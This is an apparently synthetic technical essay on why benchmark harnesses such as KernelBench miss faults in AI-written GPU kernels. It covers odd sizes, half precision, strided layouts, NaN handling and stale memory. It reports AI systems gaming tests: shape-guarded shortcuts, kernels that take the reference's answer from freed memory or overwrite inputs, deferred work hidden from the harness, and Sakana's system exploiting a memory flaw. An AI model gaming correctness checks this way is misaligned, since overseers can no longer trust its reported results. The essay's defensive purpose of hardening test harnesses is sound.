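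The fifth stage has no very small sizes. With uniform inputs between 0 and 1 and the same padding as in the table, the error from the softmax bug would exceed *AutoKernel*'s fp32 tolerance of 0.0001 at sizes 1,537 and 4,097 but not at 1,023. At its fp16 tolerance of 0.01, the kernel would pass at all three sizes.

The best test sizes depend on the tile size. In *Characterizing Real-World Bugs in Tile Programs for Automated Bug Detection*, Rathnasuriya, Song and colleagues (2026) studied 301 bugs in compilers and frameworks for tile-based kernels. For a tile size of 32, they recommend testing sizes 31, 32 and 33, along with size 1 and prime sizes. These are compiler bugs, not language models' mistakes, but both can affect the same masks and indices.

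Some bugs also appear only in very large tensors. One Triton bug in that study came from storing an element's position as a signed 32-bit integer, which can't exceed 2,147,483,647. KernelBench's ReLU tensor has 1.61 billion elements, so a kernel with the same mistake would pass the benchmark's test. With the same row length, it would fail with 5,462 or more rows, a third more than the benchmark's 4,096.

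### Why half precision needs its own runs

A kernel that is correct in fp32 can fail in fp16 or bf16. Suppose a kernel keeps its running total in the input's data type and adds 10,000 ones, one at a time. In fp32 the total is 10,000. In fp16 it stops at 2,048, because the next fp16 number is 2,050 and 2,049 rounds back down. In bf16 it stops at 256.

The two 16-bit formats, fp16 and bf16, also fail in different ways. The largest finite fp16 number is 65,504, so squaring 300 gives infinity. bf16 has about the same range as fp32 and can hold the square, but it stores numbers less precisely than fp16. A test in one format is therefore a poor substitute for a test in the other. Sarkar's tool used fp16 in place of bf16 because its Python client had no bf16 type.

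Whether a size is uneven can depend on the data type. Fast kernels often load 16 bytes at a time, which is four fp32 numbers or eight bf16 numbers. A row of 1,004 elements divides evenly by four but not by eight, so the code that handles leftover elements runs only in bf16.

KernelBench's usual format, fp32, is uncommon in at least one large production system. For *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 30 operations from Alibaba's AI servers. Nineteen ran mainly in bf16, five in an 8-bit format and only two in fp32.

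Zhang and colleagues repeated their evaluation in bf16, asking the models for kernels optimised for that format. The share of short sequences that GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99% to 84.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 94.8% to 38.1%. Some scores rose, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro's on single operations, which went from 83% to 97%. The models wrote new kernels for this test, so it doesn't show how many of the fp32 kernels would have failed in bf16. Some rejected kernels may also have been correct, because bf16 rounding error can exceed the test's tolerance of 0.01.

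Sarkar's single-format results provide little evidence about data types. Testing only in fp32 or only in fp16 caught two more cases than mixing them, which could easily be chance, and none of the planted bugs was specific to one format. The three false alarms in fp16 all came from one correct kernel whose error was close to the tolerance.

Using too little precision inside an fp32 kernel is a related problem. *Measuring the Checker* reports that the official check missed 78.6% of its precision faults. Most of those misses (169 of about 213) came from one edit, which passes an fp32 result through fp16 before storing it. For ordinary values, this changes the result by at most about 0.05%. KernelBench's tolerance is deliberately loose, partly to allow lower precision, so whether the edit is a fault depends on the task's rules. For an output of 70,000, the edit is clearly a fault, because fp16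 turns that value into infinity.

### Tensors with gaps and reordered elements

Two tensors can have the same shape, type and values but a different layout in memory. For example, PyTorch can transpose a 2 × 3 table stored as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 without moving any data. It changes the strides instead, which are the distances in memory between neighbouring rows and between neighbouring columns. The transposed rows are [1, 4], [2, 5] and [3, 6], but a kernel that ignores the strides and reads memory from start to finish gets [1, 2], [3, 4] and [5, 6].

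Harnesses rarely expose this mistake because functions such as `torch.rand` return contiguous tensors, whose elements lie in memory in reading order without gaps. A tester can build a non-contiguous input with the same values by storing a transposed copy of the data and transposing it back. A slice that starts one element into a tensor is also useful, since a kernel that loads 16 bytes at a time may need an address that is a multiple of 16.

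Rathnasuriya and colleagues attribute 35 of the 301 bugs they studied (11.6%) to wrong indices or strides, and recommend testing non-contiguous, transposed and offset tensors. In *Measuring the Checker*, a language model wrote optimised kernels for 60 random problems. Three were faulty, and one of those crashed because it loaded several numbers at once from a misaligned address.

None of these studies measures how often AI-written kernels fail on unusual layouts. Sarkar's generator varied the strides, but the client program made every tensor contiguous before the kernel received it. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Zhu and colleagues that lists missing layout tests among KernelBench's weaknesses. The survey also found that the benchmark overstated correctness on single operations by 31%, but that figure is for all the extra tests combined, not layout tests alone.

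A kernel can avoid the problem by copying its input into a contiguous tensor first. For the ReLU task, the copy would read and write as much memory as the operation itself, roughly doubling the run time. Rejecting non-contiguous inputs with an error adds almost no time.

### Should a kernel have to work at other sizes?

Zhang and colleagues kept the shapes fixed in their hidden tests because kernels can run faster when sizes are known in advance, as GPT-5.5's loop over exactly 64 channels did. Known sizes also determine how many numbers a kernel loads at once and how much on-chip memory it reserves. They think testing other shapes would measure robustness to shape changes rather than the quality of the optimisation. They add that new shapes can't catch shortcuts guarded by a shape check, such as GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel.

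GPT-5.5 wrote the two kernels that the researchers cleared after both language-model reviewers had flagged them. The first, with the 64-channel loop, stops early if there are fewer channels, but if there are more, it ignores the rest and returns a wrong answer without warning. The second, for an image-processing network, adds up exactly 128 terms. The benchmark sets that width to 128, but the reference's default is 512, where the kernel would include only a quarter of the terms. The reviewers had been told to consider whether a kernel was correct beyond the tested shapes, so they were applying a different standard from the researchers'.

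Other researchers want kernels to generalise. In robust-kbench, Lange and colleagues test each kernel with several input configurations. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) argues that a kernel offered as implementing an operation should work for the operation's whole class of shapes. It proposes testing matrix multiplication at random values of M, N and K, and rejecting kernels that work only at the benchmark's sizes. Deployed systems need some flexibility, and *GenAI for Systems* (2026) points to FlashInfer-Bench, which takes irregular batch sizes from systems in use.

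Models may also tailor kernels to the input shape less than defenders of fixed shapes assume. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) asked models for CUDA kernels at ten input sizes. The models kept reusing a few tile settings, and three values covered up to 78% of the matrix-multiplication kernels. The share of correct kernels hardly changed with size. This weakens the claim that models need to know the exact shape, but not the claim that a good programmer can use it. The results don't show whether models hard-code loop limits.

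The dispute is easier to settle if each task declares which shapes a kernel must support. Production data suggests how. Yang and colleagues keep the dimensions that a model's design fixes, and vary the number of tokens (pieces of text) from one to a long document. Their 30 operations have 440 shapes between them, including 56 for RMSNorm alone. A declaration for such an operation might look like this:

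| Property | Declared range | Tests inside it | Tests outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels | 64 only | 64 | 63 and 65 |
| Tokens | 1 to 8,192 | 1, 3, 31, 33, 1,025, 8,191 and 8,192 | 8,193 |
| Data type | fp32 and bf16 | Both, at every size | fp16 |
| Layout | Contiguous only | Contiguous | Transposed |

The kernel must match the reference for inputs within the declared range, and either stop with an error or call the reference for any others. Under this declaration, the 64-channel loop is a fair optimisation, provided the kernel checks the number of channels. If the declared range were 1 to 512 channels, the same loop would be a bug, and a test with 65 channels could expose it. A kernel could still use the fast loop for 64 channels and a general one for other channel counts, as long as the harness tests both.

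The task's author should set the range and include it in the prompt. If the kernel's author could choose the range afterwards, they could limit it to the tested shape when the kernel works at no other. The harness should also time the kernel at several sizes in the range, because most of the kernels that fell short in Gallego's hidden tests were correct but slow. If a benchmark is meant for a kernel that handles only one size, the declared range is that size, and tests at any other size should check only that the kernel rejects the input or falls back to the reference.

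## NaN, infinity and other special values

A test can cover every declared shape and data type and still use only ordinary numbers. Floating-point formats also have four kinds of special value, and a kernel that matches the reference on ordinary numbers can fail on these.

| Value | How it arises | How it behaves |
|---|---|---|
| Infinity (∞ or −∞) | A result is too large for the format, such as e¹⁰⁰ in fp32, or a program divides 1 by 0 | ∞ + 1 = ∞ and 1/∞ = 0 |
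| NaN ("not a number") | An operation has no meaningful answer, such as 0/0, ∞ − ∞, 0 × ∞ or √−1 | Arithmetic on NaN gives NaN, and NaN is not greater than, less than or equal to anything, including itself |
| Negative zero | A tiny negative result rounds to zero, or a program computes −1 × 0 | It equals ordinary zero, but 1/−0 is −∞ |
| Subnormal number | A result lies between zero and the smallest normal number, about 10⁻³⁸ in fp32 | It holds fewer digits, and some kernels replace it with zero to save time |

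NaN and the infinities, together called non-finite values, are common in neural networks. If training becomes unstable, the weights can grow until a product overflows to infinity, and subtracting infinity from infinity later gives NaN. Attention kernels also use −∞ on purpose as the score for positions that should be ignored, because e to the power −∞ is 0, which gives those positions zero weight.

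When a computation fails on a GPU, NVIDIA's maths library returns a default result instead of throwing an exception, as a reply in the forum thread *NaN results* explains. A user in another thread, *CUDA Math Library*, reports that the exponential of 1,073,741,824 raises an overflow exception in C but returns infinity in CUDA. A NaN in the output may therefore be the only sign of a failure.

### A ReLU that turns NaN into zero

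A natural way to write ReLU in CUDA is `fmaxf(x, 0.0f)`, which returns the larger of x and 0. But if one argument is NaN, `fmaxf` returns the other, according to NVIDIA's *__nv_fmaxf*. A kernel written this way therefore returns 0 for NaN, while PyTorch's ReLU returns NaN.

The one-line ReLU kernel in the first section, `x[i] > 0 ? x[i] : 0`, has the same fault. NaN > 0 is false, so the kernel returns 0. Writing `x[i] < 0 ? 0 : x[i]` instead returns NaN and takes no more work.

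The revised IEEE 754 standard for floating-point arithmetic recommends two versions of maximum, according to *RFC*, a compiler developers' thread. `maximum` returns NaN if any input is NaN, and `maximumNumber` returns NaN only if every input is. Rust's *maximumf32* follows `maximum`, which also treats −0 as smaller than +0. Triton's `maximum` function has a `propagate_nan` setting that is off by default. A model that writes the obvious line of CUDA or Triton therefore gets a maximum that ignores NaN when another input is a number, whereas PyTorch's returns NaN.

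The substitution can hide a failure in training. Suppose a layer produces [0.5, NaN, 2]. With PyTorch's ReLU, the sum of the outputs is NaN, and a training script that checks for NaN will stop. With `fmaxf`, the sum is 2.5 and training continues. People make this mistake too. In *ReLU Clips NaNs to Zero*, an MXNet user traced a bug and found that MXNet's ReLU had been hiding it.

A NaN helped Shah and Shrestha find a fault while they were training a 1.1-billion-parameter model with their own kernels. A parameter had drifted to the wrong sign, so the model's internal state grew at each step instead of shrinking. The state overflowed and produced a NaN near step 250. A kernel that replaced NaN with an ordinary number could have hidden the fault.

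Zhang and colleagues print a kernel by GPT-5.5 that can remove every trace of a NaN from its output. The task multiplies by a matrix, adds a bias, applies hardtanh and Mish (another smooth relative of ReLU), and normalises the result. One NaN in an input row makes the whole row NaN after the multiplication. The kernel computes hardtanh as `fminf(1, fmaxf(-1, v))`, which turns each NaN into −1, and Mish turns each −1 into −0.30. Because the values are now all equal, normalisation reduces them to zero. With a newly created layer, the kernel returns a row of zeros, apart from rounding, where PyTorch returns a row of NaNs.

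The reference implementation may not handle NaN reliably either. *Kernel Contracts* cites tests by Wen and colleagues in which batch normalisation on AMD hardware replaced NaN with values interpolated from nearby data. On Apple's Metal, a reshape, which should only rearrange elements, turned NaN into 0. A tester should check what the reference does with a NaN on the machine that will run the test.

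### Comparing outputs that contain special values

The usual comparison, |x − y| ≤ atol + rtol·|y|, is unreliable for non-finite values. If the reference value y is infinite, the tolerance is infinite too, so any finite x passes.

| Reference | Kernel | Formula alone | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 5 | Pass | Fail |
| ∞ | −∞ | Pass | Fail |
| ∞ | ∞ | Fail, because ∞ − ∞ is NaN | Pass |
| NaN | NaN | Fail | Pass |
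| NaN | 0 | Fail | Fail |

PyTorch's *torch.testing.assert_close* describes a comparison in which infinities match only if they are equal, and NaNs match each other only if the tester sets `equal_nan=True`. The setting is off by default, and *torch_isclose function* documents the same default for the R version of `isclose`. Zhang and colleagues call `allclose` without the setting, so even a correct kernel would fail wherever the reference returned NaN. They avoid this by dropping inputs for which the reference output isn't finite, but then the test never checks outputs that should be NaN or infinite.

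A handwritten comparison can make the opposite mistake. Suppose a harness computes `error`, the largest difference between the outputs, and rejects the kernel if `error > tolerance`. If `error` is NaN, that comparison is false and the kernel passes. Accepting the kernel only if `error <= tolerance` avoids this.

A safer procedure compares the special values first:

1. Convert the reference's output to the kernel's output format. A reference value of 70,000 becomes infinity in fp16, so a correct fp16 kernel should return infinity too.
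2. Check that NaN appears at exactly the same positions in both outputs.
3. Do the same for ∞ and −∞ separately.
4. Apply the tolerance to the remaining, finite elements.

The harness should compare the positions of NaNs, not their raw bytes, because fp32 has about 16.8 million bit patterns for NaN.

The special values should also be sparse. If 1% of the inputs are NaN, a row of 1,000 numbers has only a 0.004% chance of containing none. Almost every row sum would be NaN, and a kernel that returned nothing but NaN would pass almost everywhere. Putting one NaN in one row and none in the others tests whether the NaN reaches every output that depends on it and no others. This test can expose, for example, a kernel that masks unwanted elements by multiplying them by 0, since 0 × NaN is NaN.

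Requiring an exact match is risky for finite inputs close to the overflow limit. In fp32, adding 3 × 10³⁸, 3 × 10³⁸ and −3 × 10³⁸ from left to right gives infinity, because the first sum is too large. Adding the last two first gives 3 × 10³⁸. Both orders are reasonable, so a tester who wants to check infinities should insert them directly.

Ordinary tolerances hide errors in how a kernel handles subnormal numbers. *Kernel Contracts* suggests testing with inputs around 2⁻¹⁴⁰, or 7 × 10⁻⁴³. If a kernel replaces such an input with zero, the error is far below any absolute tolerance in use. The error becomes visible if the kernel computes a logarithm, which is −97 for the subnormal input and −∞ for zero. Similarly, dividing by the output can reveal a zero with the wrong sign.

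### Why Sarkar's tests rejected correct kernels

Sarkar compared ways to choose test inputs, including two that used special values. The first, NaN-injected, replaced 5% of the numbers with NaN, infinity or zero. The second, adversarial, drew each number from one of five equally likely groups: zeros, tiny numbers, numbers near a tenth of the format's maximum, numbers between −1,000 and 1,000, and non-finite values.

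| Strategy | Faulty runs caught | Correct runs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 79 of 80 (99%) | 120 of 128 (94%) |
| NaN-injected | 75 of 80 (94%) | 93 of 128 (73%) |
| Boundary shapes, ordinary values | 62 of 80 (78%) | 0 of 128 |

The false alarms came from the checker. Its `check_nan` flag failed any output containing NaN, even if the reference had produced the same NaN from the same input, so it rejected correct kernels that propagated NaN.

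The flag also inflated the recall figures, since a test that rejects nearly everything will catch nearly every bug. Ordinary values with the default mix of shapes caught 57 of the 80 faulty runs. If the special values revealed nothing new and the flag fired as often on faulty kernels as on correct ones, the NaN-injected strategy would catch about 74 runs and the adversarial strategy about 79. Sarkar observed almost exactly these numbers, so the experiment provides no evidence that special values found any of these bugs.

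Sarkar proposes accepting a NaN if the reference also returns one, but didn't rerun the experiment with that change. Until the checker is fixed, he recommends using these inputs only to investigate kernels already suspected of being wrong. The change might not remove every false alarm, because adding numbers near a tenth of the maximum can overflow in one order and not in another. Correct kernels could therefore still differ in which outputs are infinite.

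### An audit of 2,638 accepted kernels

In August 2026, Shah and Shrestha published a large audit of Triton kernels, comparing non-finite values by position. GPT-5 had written the kernels for *Dr. Kernel* over five turns, with test results after each turn. *Dr. Kernel* used them to start training its own model, so any faults in the kernels were also in that model's training examples.

The public collection has 8,920 entries. Shah and Shrestha selected seven classes of operation, such as matrix multiplication, softmax and reductions, which gave them 3,134 kernels. They kept 2,638 of these after removing 164 with no recorded speedup, 51 whose reference took no floating-point tensor as input, and 281 that failed because of the compiler or the test environment.

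The collection doesn't directly record whether a kernel was correct, so Shah and Shrestha treat a recorded speedup as proof that the kernel was accepted. This is reasonable because the *Dr. Kernel* environment times only kernels that match the reference on its random inputs, but imperfect because about 6% of the kernels failed KernelBench's original check.

The verifier has twelve checks, called gates. Two didn't apply, because these kernels compute no gradients and came without data on their hardware use. The table shows the other ten. Each percentage covers only the kernels to which that gate applied.

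| What the gate requires | Kernels that failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| NaN and infinities at the same positions as in the reference | 868 | 34.2% |
| Correct values on varied inputs, including zeros, 10⁶ and 10⁻⁶ | 608 | 23.6% |
| Correct values at other shapes | 420 | 18.1% |
| An fp32 running total when the input is fp16 | 352 | 13.8% |
| Sums within a calculated rounding limit | 351 | 13.7% |
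| Correct values in fp32, fp16 and bf16 | 287 | 11.3% |
| Subnormals handled as in the reference | 238 | 9.3% |
| Correct sums on an input that exposes a bad order of addition | 136 | 5.3% |
| Identical bytes in five runs | 126 | 4.9% |
| Output on the same device as the input | 45 | 1.8% |

At least one violation appeared in 62.1% of the kernels. Shah and Shrestha put more weight on a second figure, 39.5%, which counts only failures that would remain failures at any tolerance. Both figures depend on the NaN and infinity gate.

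| | All gates | Without the NaN and infinity gate |
|---|---|---|
| At least one violation | 1,639 (62.1%) | 1,132 (42.9%) |
| A failure that involves no tolerance | 1,043 (39.5%) | 229 (8.7%) |

The 229 consist of 126 kernels whose output varied between runs, 62 that failed to run, 25 that reused memory holding an earlier output, and 16 that caused a CUDA error. Some of these are also debatable. Rounding alone can make output vary between runs, and *Kernel Contracts* cites two PyTorch operations that vary by up to about 0.000005. Shah and Shrestha acknowledge that some of the 62 failures to run may be compiler problems. Excluding the 126 and the 62 leaves 41 kernels, or 1.6%.

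The 42.9% figure is more informative about ordinary errors, because it includes wrong values and failures at other shapes. It also depends on tolerances and on whether a kernel should have to work in formats and sizes that its author never saw. One clear failure is an RMSNorm kernel that returns NaN for a finite input of 10⁶. The square of that input is 10¹², far below the fp32 limit, so the kernel probably uses fp16 somewhere.

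### How far to trust the audit

Shah and Shrestha took several precautions against making the verifier too strict. They skipped any input that the reference couldn't run, and didn't penalise a kernel for a NaN or infinity that the reference also produced. They left subnormals out of the 39.5% because production kernels often replace them with zero on purpose. Including them would raise the figure to 43.7%. They also wrote nineteen deliberately broken kernels, and the verifier rejected all of them.

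They then tested the verifier in four ways:

- **Known-good kernels.** Seven of their own kernels passed every gate that applied. The researchers had used six of these to set the tolerances, so only the seventh is an independent test of those.
- **Thresholds.** They added errors of known size to correct outputs. Each threshold they tested this way lay between the rounding error of a correct kernel and the error of a wrong one, though one cleared the latter by a factor of only 1.2.
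- **KernelBench's code.** They had rewritten KernelBench's check for the comparison. On 1,030 kernels, the rewritten check and the original agreed 98.5% of the time.
- **Manual review.** They traced 31 kernels that KernelBench accepted and their verifier rejected. They judged 16 to be broken outright, 8 to be wrong only under a stricter tolerance, and 7 to be out of scope.

The manual review is the most useful of these because only it can show whether a rejected kernel is really faulty. It also gives the most reason for caution, since only about half of the rejections were clear-cut. The researchers chose the 31 cases to cover every kind of failure, so the proportions don't apply to the whole collection.

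The results were similar on older software, where 68.6% of 245 kernels had a violation. By contrast, all 213 CUDA kernels in a second collection, from Sakana AI, failed at least one gate, mostly because they supported only fp32. With the precision failures set aside, 43 (20.2%) still failed, 37 of them because they worked only for certain input shapes. The published counts include no failures on NaN or infinity. That may reflect the choice of kernels, because the researchers took the first suitable entries instead of a random sample. If most of those entries were matrix multiplications, ordinary arithmetic would have propagated NaN without special handling.

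The main collection offers some support for this explanation. Reductions, which include maxima and minima, had the highest rate of failures that involve no tolerance, at 59.1%, compared with 34.2% for matrix multiplication.

### Did anyone promise to handle NaN?

The obvious objection to the audit is that the kernels came with no promise to support NaN or infinity. GPT-5 wrote them using feedback from tests on random numbers, which would rarely if ever include either value, and many users will never deliberately pass one to a kernel.

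Shah and Shrestha reply that each kernel is a drop-in replacement for a particular PyTorch module, so the module defines what the kernel should do. If the module passes NaN on and the kernel returns an ordinary number, swapping one for the other changes the program's behaviour. They apply this standard even where the new behaviour might be better. For example, if an attention mask blocks every position in a row, softmax computes −∞ − (−∞) and returns NaN. A kernel that returns zeros for that row may be more useful, but it doesn't match the module.

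The reply is convincing for a kernel that will be used in a training system, where NaN serves as an alarm. It is less convincing when the goal is to measure how well GPT-5 writes kernels, because neither the tests nor their feedback gave the model a reason to preserve NaN. Readers who accept the objection should use the figures without that gate, 42.9% and 8.7%.

As with shapes, the task's author should choose how the kernel handles special values and state the choice in the prompt. *Kernel Contracts* proposes that every kernel declare one of three policies for non-finite inputs: pass them on, mask them in a documented way, or stop with an error. It also proposes that kernels declare whether they preserve subnormals or replace them with zero. Requiring NaN to pass through has almost no effect on performance for ReLU, but it rules out a large performance gain for some operations.

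### A cumulative product that stops at zero

GPT-5.5's kernel for KernelBench's cumulative-product task, which turns [2, 3, 4] into [2, 6, 24], is one of those cases. The kernel fills the output with zeros, then goes along each row, multiplying the running product by the next number and storing the result. It stops as soon as the product is exactly zero. The kernel ran 4.3 times as fast as PyTorch.

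The benchmark's inputs make the kernel stop early. The natural logarithm of a uniform value between 0 and 1 averages −1, so each factor on average divides the product by e, or about 2.7. The smallest positive fp32 number is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, or e⁻¹⁰³, and anything less than half of that rounds to zero. The product reaches zero after roughly 105 factors, and the kernel skips the other 99.7% of the row's 32,768 numbers.

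Skipping the input saves at most half of the memory traffic, because the kernel still has to write a full table of zeros. The rest of the speedup must come from PyTorch's version running slower than the memory bandwidth allows.

Zhang and colleagues count the kernel as a hack, and both language models that reviewed it also classified it as one. Claude Sonnet 4.6's reason was that the kernel would give wrong answers for inputs of 1 or more, because it leaves zeros where there should be products. The printed code doesn't support this. If the product never reaches zero, the loop computes the whole row. If it does reach zero, the remaining products are also zero as long as the remaining inputs are finite.

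Take the row [10⁻³⁰, 10⁻³⁰, 10³⁰, 10³⁰]. The exact product is 1, but in fp32 the second step gives 10⁻⁶⁰, which rounds to zero, and every later product is zero too. The kernel returns the same values as a reference that multiplies from left to right. (A reference that multiplied each pair separately would compute 0 × ∞ and return NaN, but that difference comes from the order of multiplication and not from stopping early.)

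GPT-5.5, reviewing a kernel written by the same model, correctly explained that the kernel is wrong because NaN or infinity may follow a zero. For the input [0, ∞, 2], the reference returns [0, NaN, NaN], but the kernel returns [0, 0, 0].

The outputs also differed harmlessly in the sign of zero. When the researchers negated the inputs, the correct products alternated between 0 and −0, but the kernel had filled in positive zeros. The two compare as equal, so the kernel passed. The paper calls the outputs bit-identical, which can't be quite right for that test.

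The paper also says that the product underflows to zero on all four versions of the inputs, but this isn't true of the tripled version. The logarithm of a tripled input averages ln 3 − 1, or about 0.1, so the product tends to grow by about 10% per factor and overflows to infinity after roughly 900 factors, which is why the researchers had to drop this version. Keeping it wouldn't have exposed the kernel, because the product would almost never reach zero. The kernel would have processed the whole row and lost only its speed advantage.

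A single NaN can expose the difference only if it is far enough along the row. If the NaN is at position 50, the product is still positive when the kernel gets there, so the kernel correctly returns NaN from that point on. If the NaN is at position 5,000, the kernel has stopped before reaching it and returns zeros. On a row of 64 numbers, the product would almost never reach zero, so the kernel would pass wherever the NaN was.

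Stopping at zero is a fair optimisation if the task guarantees finite inputs, but it is a bug if the kernel has to replace PyTorch's function in every case. Fixing the bug would slow the kernel significantly, because it would have to check the rest of each row for NaN and infinity, and it was written to skip those reads.

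## Stale memory and fresh buffers

A kernel's output can also depend on the old contents of the memory it uses, which the tester didn't choose. If that memory still holds the reference's answer, a kernel that computes nothing can pass, whatever the input's shape, data type or values.

### Why freed memory keeps its contents

Asking the GPU's driver for new memory can stall the program, and damek's *Notes* gives this as a reason to avoid such requests. PyTorch's memory allocator therefore keeps the memory it has already obtained, divides it into blocks, and reuses them. When a program no longer needs a tensor, the allocator marks its block as free but leaves the numbers in place, because erasing them takes time and whatever uses the block next will normally overwrite them. The next request for a tensor of the same size often gets the same block.

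Programs usually create a kernel's output tensor with `torch.empty`, which reserves memory without writing to it. Clearing the memory first would be wasted work if the kernel fills every position.

KernelBench has a task that multiplies two lower-triangular matrices, which contain only zeros above the diagonal. The reference multiplies them and then calls `tril`, which sets everything above the diagonal to zero. The product of two such matrices is already lower-triangular, so the second step changes nothing. Suppose A has rows [1, 0] and [2, 3], and B has rows [4, 0] and [5, 6]. One trial can then go like this:

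1. The harness stores A and B in blocks 1 and 2.
2. The reference multiplies them and writes the product, 4, 0, 23 and 18, to block 3.
3. The reference applies `tril` and writes the result to block 4, which the harness keeps for the comparison.
4. Nothing needs block 3 any more, so the allocator marks it as free. It still holds 4, 0, 23 and 18.
5. The generated program calls `torch.empty` for its 2 × 2 output and receives block 3.
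6. It launches a kernel that writes nothing, then returns block 3.
7. The harness compares blocks 3 and 4, finds them identical and accepts the kernel.

New random inputs don't help, because the reference computes the new answer just before the kernel runs. The allocator doesn't reuse block 4 while the harness is using it, so the flaw requires a second copy of the answer. That copy can be an intermediate result, as here, or the original output if the harness copies it elsewhere and frees the block.

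Stale memory can also hide the bug in a kernel that writes only part of its output. For example, the kernel that rounds down its number of blocks never writes the last 232 outputs of a 1,000-number row. If the memory it is given for its output already holds the right answer, those 232 values will be correct, and the uneven size won't expose the bug.

All of this can happen without any intent to cheat. For example, a kernel may write nothing because it failed to start and the program didn't check for the error.

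### METR, Sakana AI and Kevin

In February 2025, METR reported that while inspecting solutions to its modified KernelBench by hand, it found one that was far too fast and removed it. METR believes that `torch.empty` had reallocated the memory used by the reference, so the solution got the reference's answer without computing it. METR scored each problem by the fastest correct result, and most of its models made 300 attempts per problem, so one such kernel could distort a problem's score.

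That same month, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which uses language models to translate PyTorch code into CUDA and an evolutionary search to make it faster. The company claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times on common operations. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), Sakana had already discarded some early results because the system had reused results from an earlier PyTorch run. Outside testers then failed to reproduce the published speedups. By 24 February the company had admitted that the system had found a memory exploit, which in a number of cases "allowed it to avoid checking for correctness". Sakana apologised and promised to revise the paper.

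The revised version of *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad et al., 2025) credits the Twitter user @main_horse with helping to find the exploit. It says the exploit affected "a small percentage of cases" but gives no count and doesn't explain the mechanism. The Hacker News commenter porridgeraisin reconstructed the mechanism as the lower-triangular trial traced above. That explanation fits Sakana's description, though it comes from an anonymous outsider.

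Sakana kept some of its speedup claims. Its revised report gives a median of 1.52 times PyTorch's speed on the 186 of 250 tasks where the system at least matched PyTorch. It still lists speedups of 50 times or more for diagonal-matrix multiplication and fused 3D convolutions. These are probably the two examples that Lange and colleagues later examined for robust-kbench, where one kernel skipped multiplications by zero and the other hardcoded a constant output. If so, fixing the memory exploit would have left both speedups intact.

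*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, July 2025) describes the same kind of flaw in KernelBench's harness. The researchers were using reinforcement learning to train Kevin-32B, a model that writes CUDA kernels, on 180 of the benchmark's tasks. The tested kernel could receive the reference's output tensor as its own, so a kernel that computed only part of the answer would still pass. They fixed this by running the kernel before the reference. They don't report how often Kevin-32B had benefited from the flaw.

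Scaling Intelligence also lists empty kernels that reuse the reference's memory among the common reward hacks it has seen. None of these accounts gives a rate. The closest figure is from Shah and Shrestha's audit, in which 25 of 2,638 accepted kernels (0.9%) reused memory holding an earlier output.

### Which program should run first?

If the kernel runs first, the current answer isn't in memory yet, but the kernel can change the inputs before the reference reads them. Suppose the task is ReLU and both programs receive the same tensor, [−1.5, 0.2, 3.0]. The kernel could overwrite the tensor with zeros and return zeros. The reference would then compute the ReLU of zeros, and the outputs would match.

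An honest mistake can have a similar effect. A kernel might compute ReLU in place, overwriting its input [−1.5, 0.2, 3.0] with [0, 0.2, 3.0]. The reference would then apply ReLU to the overwritten input and get the same result, so the kernel would pass. In a real network, a later layer that also uses the original input would get 0 instead of −1.5.

KernelBench now has unit tests for both problems, using kernels written to cheat. Some reuse results from the reference run, and others modify the inputs. The tests check that the harness either fails these kernels or flags them as too fast. A speed flag is the weaker protection, because a kernel that computes most of its output and takes the rest from old memory may not look unusually fast.

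Giving each program its own copy of the inputs resolves the conflict. The kernel can run first, and the reference still gets the original values. The harness must also make sure the kernel has finished. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), an NVIDIA benchmark, describes kernels that return an object which does the computation only when the harness compares it with the reference. Others move work to a separate GPU queue, called a stream, which the timer doesn't cover. Work delayed in either way could run after the reference and read its answer. The harness should therefore wait for all GPU work to finish, check that the output is an ordinary tensor, and save a copy before starting the reference.

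From the second trial on, memory may still hold the previous trial's answer. New input values make that answer wrong, so a kernel that returns it should fail. They can't expose a kernel that copies the current trial's reference output, because that output is correct for the new inputs.

They also offer little protection on tasks whose output barely changes from draw to draw. In the hinge-loss task, for example, the correct loss has a standard deviation of 0.0028, so the difference between two draws has a standard deviation of 0.0039. With an allowed error of 0.002, the previous trial's answer would pass about 39% of the time.

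### Filling the output with a wrong value

Even if the answer isn't in memory, a kernel that skips part of its output can pass when the leftover values are close enough to the correct ones. Martínez and Sorensen (2026), in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, found that KernelBench accepted a softmax kernel that never wrote half of its output positions. Many of the correct values were around 0.0000025 and the absolute tolerance was 0.0001, so a skipped position passed if it held zero or any similarly small number.

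A harness can catch skipped writes by filling the output memory with NaN before the kernel runs, a technique called poisoning. Any position the kernel skips is still NaN afterwards and fails at every tolerance, provided the comparison handles NaN correctly.

Poisoning also exposes kernels that add to their output without clearing it first. Memory straight from the driver often contains zeros, so such a kernel can pass a test but produce wrong results later, when it receives a used block. Adding to NaN gives NaN, which makes the fault visible immediately.

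The difficulty is that a generated program usually creates its own output tensor, so the harness has no chance to fill it. There are several ways round this:

- The task can require the kernel to write to an output tensor that the harness supplies.
- The harness can reserve blocks of the right size, fill them with NaN and free them just before the kernel runs. This isn't certain to work, because the allocator may choose a different free block.
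- PyTorch's deterministic mode can fill every tensor from `torch.empty` with NaN, or with the largest possible value for integers. It slows programs down, so it suits correctness runs but not timed ones.

The last two methods don't reach memory that a kernel requests from the driver without going through PyTorch.

Integer and boolean types have no NaN. For these, the harness can run the kernel twice on the same inputs, filling the output memory with 0 before the first run and 1 before the second. If a position differs between the runs, the kernel probably never wrote to it.

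Poisoning fails if the kernel's own code overwrites the fill. If the faulty softmax program created its output with `torch.zeros`, the skipped positions would hold zeros again. Catching the fault would then require different inputs, such as a short row or a row with one large value.

### New buffers, new addresses and overlapping tensors

A newly allocated output can still contain old values. In the lower-triangular trial, the empty kernel's output was a new tensor, but it reused an old block of memory. Emptying PyTorch's cache may not fix this, because it returns free blocks to the driver, which may reallocate the same memory without clearing it.

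Changing the addresses of the inputs solves a different problem, which is that some kernels store outputs and look them up by input address. *SOL-ExecBench* copies the inputs before every timed run and shifts their addresses by 256 bytes each time, so such a kernel finds no stored result and has to compute the output.

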